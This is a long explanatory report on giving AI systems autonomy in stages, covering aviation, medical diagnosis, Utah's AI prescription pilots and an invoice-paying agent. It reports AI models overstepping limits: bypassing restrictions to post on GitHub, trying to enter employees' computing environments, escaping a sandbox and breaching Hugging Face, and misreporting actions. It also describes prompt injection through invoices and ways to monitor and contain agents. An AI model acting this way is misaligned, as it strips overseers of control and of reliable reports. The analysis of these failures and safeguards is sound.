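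The system has broad authority, but only for a few seconds at a time. Engineers designed it to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. It waits until slightly after an alert pilot would have pulled up, and the pilot can override it.

This task is high-stakes, since a failure can kill the pilot and destroy a very expensive aircraft. But if the system fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than without it, unless she has started to count on it. It can do new harm mainly by taking control when it shouldn't, such as during a low attack or close to another aircraft. The designers could therefore concentrate on needless activations, which they made rare by delaying the intervention. A wholesaler could apply the same idea by letting software block only payments that would empty the account, while clerks handled everything else.

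The Air Force began putting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) into operational F-16s in 2014, after testing versions of the technology since the 1980s. Older F-16s with analogue flight controls could not use it at first. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. These claims are easier to believe than most counts of accidents prevented, because the system acts so late that few of the pilots could have recovered without it. In one recording from 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness and his jet dived faster than sound before the system recovered it. Lockheed Martin began adding Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, several years earlier than planned.

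Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about their trust in the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system during the first year of a long-running field study. Pilots generally accepted the system, with a healthy scepticism, and stories of colleagues it had saved increased their trust. Activations did not damage the system's reputation, although the researchers had expected them to, and pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware instead of the system's basic logic.

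A cue on the pilot's display shows when the automatic protection is close to activating, and the interviews suggested that this cue could change how pilots fly. A pilot might use it to judge how low she can go, which would turn a last-resort protection into an ordinary flying aid. Christianson and colleagues worry about the same tendency in drivers with better brakes. The interviews did not establish how often pilots used the cue this way, and they could include only pilots who had survived.

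Auto GCAS was also easier to trust than an automated pilot would be. A human pilot does the routine flying and the system monitors for rare emergencies, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so nobody has to stay alert for hours in case the system makes a mistake.

### Dogfights, from simulator to aircraft

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its Air Combat Evolution programme to find out whether pilots would trust AI in close air combat. It chose dogfighting partly as a first step. The manoeuvres are violent but the rules are fairly clear, and a pilot who trusts software in a dogfight might then let it do more of the flying while she directs the wider battle.

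The first stage took place in a simulator, where AI systems from eight teams fought one another in August 2020. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulation made the task easier by giving the software perfect information about its opponent's position. The winning program also favoured head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The result was a better reason to continue the research than to put the program in an aircraft.

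Researchers at the University of Iowa then measured pilots' trust in a small jet. A safety pilot in the front seat flew the manoeuvres the AI chose, so the software had no direct control of the aircraft. The pilot being studied sat in the back seat, and to her the AI appeared to be flying. She worked on a separate battle-management task while sensors recorded her physical responses and where she was looking. If she kept glancing up to check on the aircraft, she presumably did not trust it much.

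Konaev and colleagues describe related methods, including recordings of brain activity that track anxiety and vigilance. They also found that few American military research programmes on autonomy studied trust directly, so DARPA's effort filled a gap. To judge whether a pilot relies on the system the right amount, researchers would need to see whether she looks up more in the situations it handles badly. Her glances alone do not show this, and interruptions have the same limitation as a measure of how people rely on coding agents. DARPA has publicised its flights much more than any findings of this kind.

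In December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over California. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacking ones. In September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA did not say which aircraft won. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

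The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That pace suits a research programme, but it means the clean record covers a series of different systems, none of which flew for long. This record would justify another flight with a safety pilot aboard, but it is far too little evidence to justify removing the pilot, and DARPA did not claim that it was enough.

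### Starting away from combat

Other military projects reduce risk by giving the machine only part of a job. Konaev and colleagues describe the US Army's interest in supply convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. The soldiers still choose the route and deal with whatever is on the road. RAND researchers estimated that this would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk than current practice, so limited autonomy could provide much of the benefit.

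The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing has started further from the front line, with software reprogramming. Engineers can inspect new software before an aircraft uses it, but nobody will have time to check the adjustments that the Air Force eventually wants its systems to make during a mission. The two jobs share little beyond some methods, so success at reprogramming would be weak evidence that the software could make those adjustments well. Christianson and colleagues do not give a test that the wing's software must pass before it takes on the second job.

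### Published criteria and private judgement

| Case | Limited first | What opened the next stage | Published pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's permits | Driverless operation | Miles, a safety case and the DMV's approval | For miles only |
| Waymo | Area, then motorways | Mostly the company's own judgement | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Speed and type of road | A vote by member countries, with new technical requirements | For the technology, not for its record in use |
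| Auto GCAS | When it may take control | Flight tests, then aircraft saved | None for moving from the F-16 to the F-35 |
| Air Combat Evolution | Simulation only | The test team's judgement, flight by flight | No |
| 350th Wing | Work on the ground | Not stated | No |

California comes closest to setting a fixed requirement for moving from one stage to the next, but its one firm number is the least informative part of the decision. The UN limits are exact, but the countries that set them loosened them before anyone had much experience of driving under them. In both systems, the published figures only partly settled whether the technology was good enough, and people had to judge the rest.

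Judgement has some advantages. Test pilots can postpone a manoeuvre because something felt wrong on the last flight, which a mileage rule would not require. It is also hard to set a sensible threshold in advance for a technology nobody has used before. DARPA's arrangement was reasonable because the trained pilots had agreed to the risk, could switch the AI off and did not fly near the public.

Those conditions do not hold for a robotaxi on an ordinary street, where pedestrians have not agreed to the risk and must rely on the company or a regulator to judge it well. California would protect them better if it published the collision and failure rates at which it would refuse an application, and if it required approval for large fleet increases, as it does for new neighbourhoods. Companies would probably object that fixed thresholds encourage them to test on easy roads. Requiring test miles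 throughout the intended domain already partly prevents this, and the DMV could still refuse a car that met the thresholds but worried its reviewers.

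## How has medicine introduced AI that acts without a clinician?

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic AI system in the United States usually has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exactly what the system is for. The FDA authorises the system for that intended use, which limits it much as an operational design domain limits a self-driving car. The intended use can restrict which patients the system assesses, which condition it looks for, what equipment supplies its data and what answers it may give. The company may not market the system for anything else, although doctors can generally use a device outside its intended use if they think it will help a patient.

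### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness and often goes unnoticed at first. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether she needs to see a specialist.

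| Limit | IDx-DR's intended use in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Patient | Adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Condition | Retinopathy that is more than mild, including swelling at the centre of the retina |
| Equipment | One model of camera, taking two photographs of each eye |
| Output | See a specialist, come back in 12 months, or retake the photographs |

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial on which the authorisation largely rested. IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial and enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics. The staff who took the photographs for the software had never photographed an eye before and received four hours' training. An outside contractor held the software so that IDx could not alter it. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same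 eyes, and specialists graded these without knowing the software's results. The researchers could fully analyse 819 of the patients.

| Software's answer | Specialists found disease | Specialists found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

The software caught 87% of the patients with disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. IDx had discussed targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA beforehand, so it knew much more clearly what would count as success than a robotaxi company applying to California does. The targets were a little less demanding than they look, because the statistical test only had to rule out rates of 75% and 77.5%.

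A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will examine her before treating anything. A missed case is more serious, but the 25 missed patients included only one of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Most of the others could probably have waited for the next annual screening to catch their disease. That makes the task fairly low-risk if patients come back, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend.

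Poor attendance is also the best argument for the software. Suppose 200 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients have the eye disease. If half of them see an eye doctor who detects 73% of cases, 73 are diagnosed. If the clinic instead screens everyone with software that detects 87%, 174 are diagnosed. The 73% figure is the highest of three that Abràmoff and colleagues cite from earlier studies.

The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight, and people who had already had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. These patients need a specialist anyway, so excluding them kept the software away from many of the people for whom a wrong answer would be most dangerous. The 87% therefore does not apply to the excluded patients.

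The software's restriction to one condition is easier to overlook. It was not designed to look for signs of other diseases, and it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that sometimes precede another disease of the retina. A patient who hears that the software found no disease may conclude that her eyes are healthy and cancel her next eye test, so the clinic has to explain what the software does not check for.

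*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later trial, called ACCESS, in which 100% of young people with diabetes in the autonomous screening group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. The participants were aged 8 to 21, younger than the system was authorised for. However, only about two-thirds of those with a positive result saw a specialist, and the trial did not measure whether screening preserved sight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the system is in more than 1,000 clinics, by the manufacturer's count, and that the manufacturer accepts liability for its diagnoses by contract.

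### Silent trials

In a silent trial, medicine's version of shadow operation, a model runs on live patients but clinicians do not see its output. The IDx trial was similar in that clinic staff did not see the software's diagnoses. The software missed about 13% of cases in the clinics, while an almost identical version had missed 3% in the laboratory.

Some of that gap came from a stricter comparison. In the laboratory, specialists had graded the same photographs as the software, but in the clinics they graded three-dimensional images that covered more than twice as much of the retina. The software also had to work with photographs taken by beginners, as it would when clinics used it.

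A silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto found a much larger drop. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. In development, the model ranked a randomly chosen infant with a blockage above one without 90% of the time. On new patients it did so only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

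The new patients differed from those in the original data in age and in the mix of left and right kidneys, and the hospital had changed its image format. After the team corrected for these differences, the model scored between 85% and 91% on two further groups. Nobody had used the earlier bad predictions to treat a baby.

### Approving changes in advance

An authorisation covers the system that the developer tested, including its camera. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, later developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph per eye with less contrast and a narrower view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study of this version, run at eight clinics in 2023 and designed with advice from the FDA. A new study was sensible for such a large change, but running one for every update would leave clinics using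 old software for years.

The FDA can authorise some software changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A developer can include this plan in its application for authorisation. In it, the developer lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will test each one and what result the change must achieve, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can later make those changes without a new application. The changes should normally stay within the software's intended use. Retraining the software on more photographs might qualify, but extending it from adults to children would usually need a new application.

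A plan in effect sets a test that updates must pass before release, which California's rules for deployed robotaxis don't do. This works only if the developer runs and reports the test honestly. Suppose a plan allows an update if the new version catches at least 85% of 200 cases. A version that really catches only 80% would have about a 4% chance of passing. If the developer tried five such versions, each on a new set of 200 cases, the chance that at least one would pass rises to about 20%. The plan should therefore require the developer to report failed attempts as well as the successful one.

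### Reporting only the normal chest X-rays

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only if it rates the X-ray as very likely to be normal. It passes the rest to a radiologist. The software scores how likely each X-ray is to show an abnormality and reports the X-ray as normal if the score is below a threshold that the hospital or the manufacturer chooses.

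A higher threshold saves more work but misses more disease. Plesner and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, measured this trade-off for another commercial program on X-rays from 1,961 Danish patients. Specialists judged 730 normal and 1,231 abnormal.

| Abnormal X-rays caught | Normal X-rays reported without a radiologist | Abnormal X-rays missed (at most) |
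|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 |
| 99% | 344 | 12 |
| 98% | 385 | 24 |

Lowering the requirement from 99.9% to 99% spares radiologists 165 more normal X-rays, but the software misses about 11 more abnormalities. That is about 15 X-rays spared for each additional miss. Lowering it again to 98% spares only another 41 and misses about 12 more abnormalities, or between three and four X-rays spared for each additional miss. At 98%, as many as one in 17 of the X-rays the software cleared would be abnormal.

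The radiologists' original hospital reports had caught only 87% of the abnormal X-rays. When the researchers set the software to match that rate, it missed 158 abnormal X-rays, the same number as the radiologists. But 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists', a difference that counting every miss equally would have hidden.

The researchers ran the software on old X-rays, so the results cannot show what would happen if radiologists stopped looking at the cleared ones. The prospective evidence that Oxipit offered when it gained approval was weaker. The company reported no "clinically relevant" errors in its pilot programmes, but it could count only the errors that somebody found. Oxipit did recommend a gradual start, in which a hospital first audits its old X-rays, then runs the software under supervision, and only then lets it report alone.

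Letting software report normal X-rays is riskier than it sounds, because nobody will look at those X-rays again. A patient whose retinopathy the software misses should have another screening in a year, but one with a missed lung tumour may not have another X-ray until she develops symptoms. False alarms do almost no harm, because a radiologist would have read those X-rays anyway. The task is low-risk only with a very strict threshold. At the strictest setting in the Danish study, the software would have taken over just 9% of all the X-rays.

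### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system handle prescription renewals under an agreement signed the previous October. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the state waived legal requirements that would have prevented this, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The state's contract with Doctronic, the system's developer, therefore sets the limits that a device's intended use would normally set.

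Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor, but it cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

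The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. It also had the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed two drugs: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

Doctors were originally going to check the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. With 192 drugs, 250 patients is an average of little more than one per drug. The office later changed the first stage. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the office must approve, before that group can move to the next stage.

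This is a clear improvement, but the groups may still be too broad. If they follow the nine classes on the drug list, apixaban is in the same group as aspirin, and a few hundred aspirin renewals would provide little evidence about apixaban. Checking 250 renewals could also miss rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 500, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none.

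### What the first results show

After seven months, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

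Utah's newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats patients, must reach 95% agreement before doctors' supervision can loosen. Doctronic would miss that threshold at 91% but meet it at 97%. The 97% figure is generous, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the rate but never lower it. Somebody should also recheck a sample of the agreements, as in shadow operation.

A more serious weakness of both figures is that the doctors judged each renewal on information the software had gathered, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* notes. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might never learn of it and so agree with the software's decision. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

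The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. The state welcomed that caution. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals. This would save doctors' time, but results from the cautious version would no longer apply to the one in use.

About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors had approved every renewal up to then, so the absence of incidents is evidence about the software and the doctors together.

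Doctronic had supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether the software would detect that a drug someone has taken for five years is no longer right for them.

### Is a routine renewal low-risk?

In its application, Doctronic described a routine renewal as a "lower risk patient encounter". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagreed and asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes the board as saying that, without contact with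 a physician, patients could "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians have also warned against AI prescribing.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the current stage, but it does not settle the board's main concern, which was whether the software should later renew the same drugs alone.

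Apixaban shows why the board had a point. The right dose can depend on the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A patient whose kidneys have slowly deteriorated may feel no different and answer every question honestly, and the software could renew a dose that now puts her at risk of serious bleeding. The agreement does require her to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to also require that the software have access to patients' existing health records, which could help if they contain a recent kidney test.

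Refusing to renew apixaban can be just as dangerous, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke. Doctronic's strongest argument is that many people stop taking their medicine when they cannot easily get a new prescription, especially in rural Utah, where doctors are scarce. This is a reason to make renewals quicker, but a doctor could still check renewals of blood thinners such as apixaban.

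Random checks would be a poor substitute for that doctor. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in two of them. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, they will come across one of these mistakes about every ten months, after about 20 have occurred. The state would do better to review every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and very few vitamin renewals.

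Utah's newer acne pilot involves a harder task with lower stakes. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes software from Nolla Health that examines a scan of the patient's face, rates the acne and writes a new prescription. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels, and the state excludes children, severe cases and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, but the usual harm from a wrong cream is redness, dryness or peeling.

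## How are AI agents held to small tasks, and when are they given more?

IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, can give only three answers, so it cannot prescribe insulin. An AI agent built on a general-purpose language model has no built-in limit like this. The model behind the wholesaler's agent could probably draft a contract or write to a supplier's solicitor as easily as it pays a bill. Whether it does depends on the firm's instructions and what its software tools allow.

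### Telling an agent its limits and enforcing them

The wholesaler could write "pay only bills under £500" in the agent's instructions, or have the bank refuse any larger payment from the agent's login. Suppose a fault makes the agent enter amounts in pence where the bank expects pounds, turning a £480 bill into a £48,000 payment. The bank would refuse the payment, but the written instruction wouldn't prevent it, because the agent is still paying a bill under £500.

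Written limits can also fail because of what the agent reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. An agent that pays bills reads text from outsiders, and a line at the bottom of an invoice might redirect it. In one benchmark that the review cites, such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. Newer models may resist better, but the wholesaler would have to test its own agent to find out.

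The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal. They therefore want organisations to enforce limits outside the model, mainly through permissions, isolated environments and human approval.

Permissions determine which systems an agent can reach and what it can do there. The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires and checking that access every time the agent acts. In one hypothetical case they describe, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that its software checked earlier. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling tool can then reach account functions that should have required a new check.

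An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a closed-off part of a computer system where an agent can run programs without reaching anything outside. The wholesaler's agent might open suppliers' attachments in one. The agencies also advise against letting agents write to the logs. At the wholesaler, this would stop a faulty agent from altering the record that clerks use to judge it.

Human approval suits actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The bank's software has to hold the payment until a person releases it, because an instruction to "ask first" is only another written limit. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misread an invoice may not request approval.

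Enforced limits are cruder than written ones. The bank can tell whether a payment exceeds £500, but not whether the goods arrived. The agent's instructions and training still affect how well it handles a £300 bill, while the bank's limit caps the cost of a mistake.

### Permissions that are harmless on their own

The agencies ask designers to make sure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". An agent can do this without breaking any rule if nobody has considered its permissions together. In another of the agencies' cases, an agent that installs security updates has broad permission to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that an investigator might need.

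Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent do three things:

- read the accounts inbox
- keep suppliers' records up to date
- pay bills under £500 to the bank account on file.

A manager could easily approve each of these permissions on its own. Reading email moves no money, a clerk can correct any record the agent gets wrong, and the agent can pay only known accounts. But together, they let a stranger steal a payment by emailing "our new bank details". The agent updates the record and sends the next payment to the stranger's account. The payment rule doesn't prevent this, because that account is now the one on file. The clerks' sheet already says that the agent must never change bank details, but the firm needs to enforce this by making that part of the record read-only for the agent.

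The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of permissions. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and an eleventh adds ten pairs and 45 groups of three. Nobody will review them all, but the firm can at least check whether each new permission would let the agent both change a rule, such as which accounts count as known, and act on the changed rule. It should give those two powers to different people or systems.

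Small payments can add up in the same way, and a monthly cap for each supplier would catch a pattern that the limit on single payments misses.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

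In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions for participants to post on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and bypassed restrictions that should have blocked its outside access. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub when they met such restrictions.

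OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post contained a useful training technique, so little harm came of it. If it had contained a customer's data, closing it would not have made the data private again. OpenAI had limited who could use the model, but the model's actions could still affect people outside that group.

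The company also found that every step in a long task could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that examines the sequence and can pause the session until the user has looked at it, and it turned the failures it had seen into new tests. Its models had been worse at retaining instructions over long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them better.

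OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

The episode is good evidence that a narrow release can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI does not report how many sessions it monitored or what share of the failures the monitor caught, and the replay covered only failures OpenAI already knew about. The company also graded its own results, and another organisation might have been harsher. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model tried, for no good reason and without success, to enter other employees' computing environments.

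In another isolation failure at OpenAI, models in testing escaped from a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this in July, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In August, OpenAI reduced its systems' permanent permissions, strengthened isolation and assessed paused work item by item before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A significant number of these workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to better-protected environments. This kind of rollback disrupts less work than stopping everything until the last system is ready, but it depends on the company assessing each item properly.

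### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach the model to stay within what the user intended, Axios reports. OpenAI says that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such training makes a model more likely to respect a limit but does not enforce the limit.

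Later that month, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown that the model could exceed its authority and did not always report its actions accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

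The same model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence had also been the problem with the long-running model. The reports do not show that persistence caused the later failure, but a firm that chooses an agent by how many tasks it finishes could end up with one that is worse at stopping.

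OpenAI's internal gate blocked the launch even though the company had set a date and planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. But neither report gives the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell or whether OpenAI will hold its replacement to the same standard.

### Three proposals for widening an agent's scope

Researchers have proposed more explicit rules. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) covers agents that do a company's routine work. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that map disasters from satellite images, and *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) covers business agents in general.

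| Proposal | What receives a level | Levels | What opens the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Each skill | Four, from drafting only to acting freely with later audits | A person's decision |
| Angelidis and colleagues | An agent's role in crisis mapping | Five, from fetching images to acting without approval | A set kind of evidence for each step |
| Sure | Each agent deployment | Five, from sandbox only to running approved workflows | Scores for control in 12 areas |

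Larsen and Moghaddam set the level of autonomy separately for each skill because an agent can be good at one job and poor at another. A sales agent might assess possible customers with full autonomy but only draft contract terms for a person to consider. The wholesaler's agent could pay sterling bills on its own but only suggest replies in a dispute. This approach suits language models, which tests have found to perform unevenly across tasks.

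Under Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, only a person may raise an agent's level, but a simple program with fixed rules may lower it after a serious decline. The levels are stored in files that the agents can read. Since a model might ignore them, a separate piece of software checks a verified copy of the level before any action outside the system. Larsen and Moghaddam don't specify how else an agent's results should change its level, so a manager who follows the scheme would know who has to approve more autonomy but not what evidence to ask for.

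Angelidis and colleagues are more specific about evidence. An agent would first take tests that include questions with no answer, such as a request to map flooding hidden by cloud. It would then work through past emergencies, whose official maps are available for comparison, before shadowing live emergencies. After its maps had also gone through normal quality control, it could act alone, but only on minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images. A failure at any point would move it back.

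They also want each test task repeated, because one correct run may be luck. If an agent is right in *c* of *n* runs, their estimate of the chance that *k* runs would all be right is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that is right in eight runs out of ten looks 80% reliable. The chance that five runs would all be right is 56 ÷ 252, or about 22%.

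Of the twelve published benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, only one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks, and none checked whether an agent's stated confidence matched its accuracy. In one benchmark, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another model rejected 90%. A gate based on accuracy alone could therefore give more autonomy to an agent that doesn't recognise when it should stop. Angelidis and colleagues report that no agent has formally passed even their first gate, because no benchmark provides all the results that gate requires.

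Sure separates rules a company has written down from rules its software enforces. It scores each of 12 areas, such as authority, tool safety and behaviour after a failure, from 0 to 4. A documented rule scores 2 and an enforced one scores at least 3. An agent should score 3 or 4 in its high-risk areas before it does live work.

One of Sure's examples is close to the wholesaler's situation. An employee with permission to create payments asks a finance agent to pay a vendor $75,000. The company has paid the vendor before and has its bank details on file, so an agent that checked only facts about the vendor would pay. But payments above $50,000 need a second person's approval, and nobody has given it. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system holds it and records why. Once somebody approves it, the same request goes through.

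None of the three has shown that its scheme works in practice. Larsen and Moghaddam present a position paper, and Sure describes the cases, including their before-and-after scores, as illustrations. Angelidis and colleagues analysed evidence about agents but did not test their ladder, and they found no published study that replayed past emergencies with such an agent or had one shadow live emergencies. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) also make a conceptual proposal in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, with four similar stages and oversight reduced only after measured improvement. They cite driving as a model, saying that drivers learned when to rely on each new system, but the Autopilot investigations suggest that many did not.

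The field evidence comes from organisations that used their own stages. OpenAI's account describes a rollback and a cautious return to limited use. After seven months, Utah's prescription pilot still required a doctor to approve every renewal. Neither has shown that an agent can move from close supervision to independent work without an increase in harm.

### A ladder for the invoice agent

The wholesaler can combine parts of these schemes. The figures below are examples, and a firm would set its own based on what its errors cost.

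| Rung | What the agent may do | What people do | Gate to the next rung | Rollback trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay bills under £500 from known suppliers | A clerk checks every payment the same day | 1,000 checked payments with at most two errors, neither to the wrong company | One payment to the wrong company, or three errors in a week: the agent only drafts payments |
| 2 | Pay bills up to £2,000 | A clerk checks all bills over £500 and one in 20 of the rest | 500 bills over £500 with at most one error, not to the wrong company; clerks catch 16 of 20 planted errors | One payment to the wrong company, or two errors in a month on bills over £500: return to rung 1 |
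| 3 | Also prepare payments up to £10,000 | A clerk approves each prepared payment before the bank releases it | 100 prepared payments with at most one error, not to the wrong company; 150 larger bills in shadow operation, none to the wrong company | Two wrong drafts in a month, or one that a clerk approves: return to rung 2 |
| 4 | Also prepare payments up to £50,000, except on invoices sold to finance companies | A clerk and the finance director both approve | None | One wrong payment that both people approve: return to rung 3 |

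The bank enforces the payment limits and approval requirements. The agent's instructions repeat them so that it does not waste time preparing payments the bank will refuse.

As the bills get larger, the agent handles more kinds of work but has less authority over each payment. On the fourth rung, human approval is permanent because checking large bills easily pays for itself. A clerk's approval of 20 large bills a week costs £1,040 a year, so preventing a single £20,000 error would pay for 19 years of checks.

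The second gate uses planted errors to test the clerks too, because the agent would appear to pass if nobody was looking.

A rollback trigger should fire when an agent is unreliable, but not every time a reliable one has an unlucky week. On the first rung, the agent makes about 200 payments a week. If its true error rate is 0.2%, it will reach three errors in a week by chance about once every two and a half years. If the rate has risen to 2%, it will do so in about three weeks out of four. Both figures assume the clerks find every error.

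A single payment to the wrong company triggers a rollback, because it may mean that one of the enforced limits has failed. The firm should investigate immediately.

### Who moves the agent up or down

The finance director should decide when the agent is given more to do, and record the date and the figures she relied on. Since her department gains from the time the agent saves, someone else should check the count, perhaps the firm's auditor. The vendor should have no say, because it earns more when the agent does more. The agent should not be able to change its own limits, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from altering their own privileges.

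Any clerk should be able to move the agent back to a more limited role, and software can do it when a preset condition is met. Doing so by mistake costs little. If clerks handle a day's 40 small bills by hand at £3 each, the firm spends £120 instead of the £40 it would have spent checking the agent's payments.

The firm should also practise a rollback. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend a drill before a company extends its agents to a second department, and want the first department to be able to return to its old tools the same day. The wholesaler could switch the agent off for one quiet morning each quarter to check that the clerks still remember how to enter a part-delivery by hand.

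### What an update should reset

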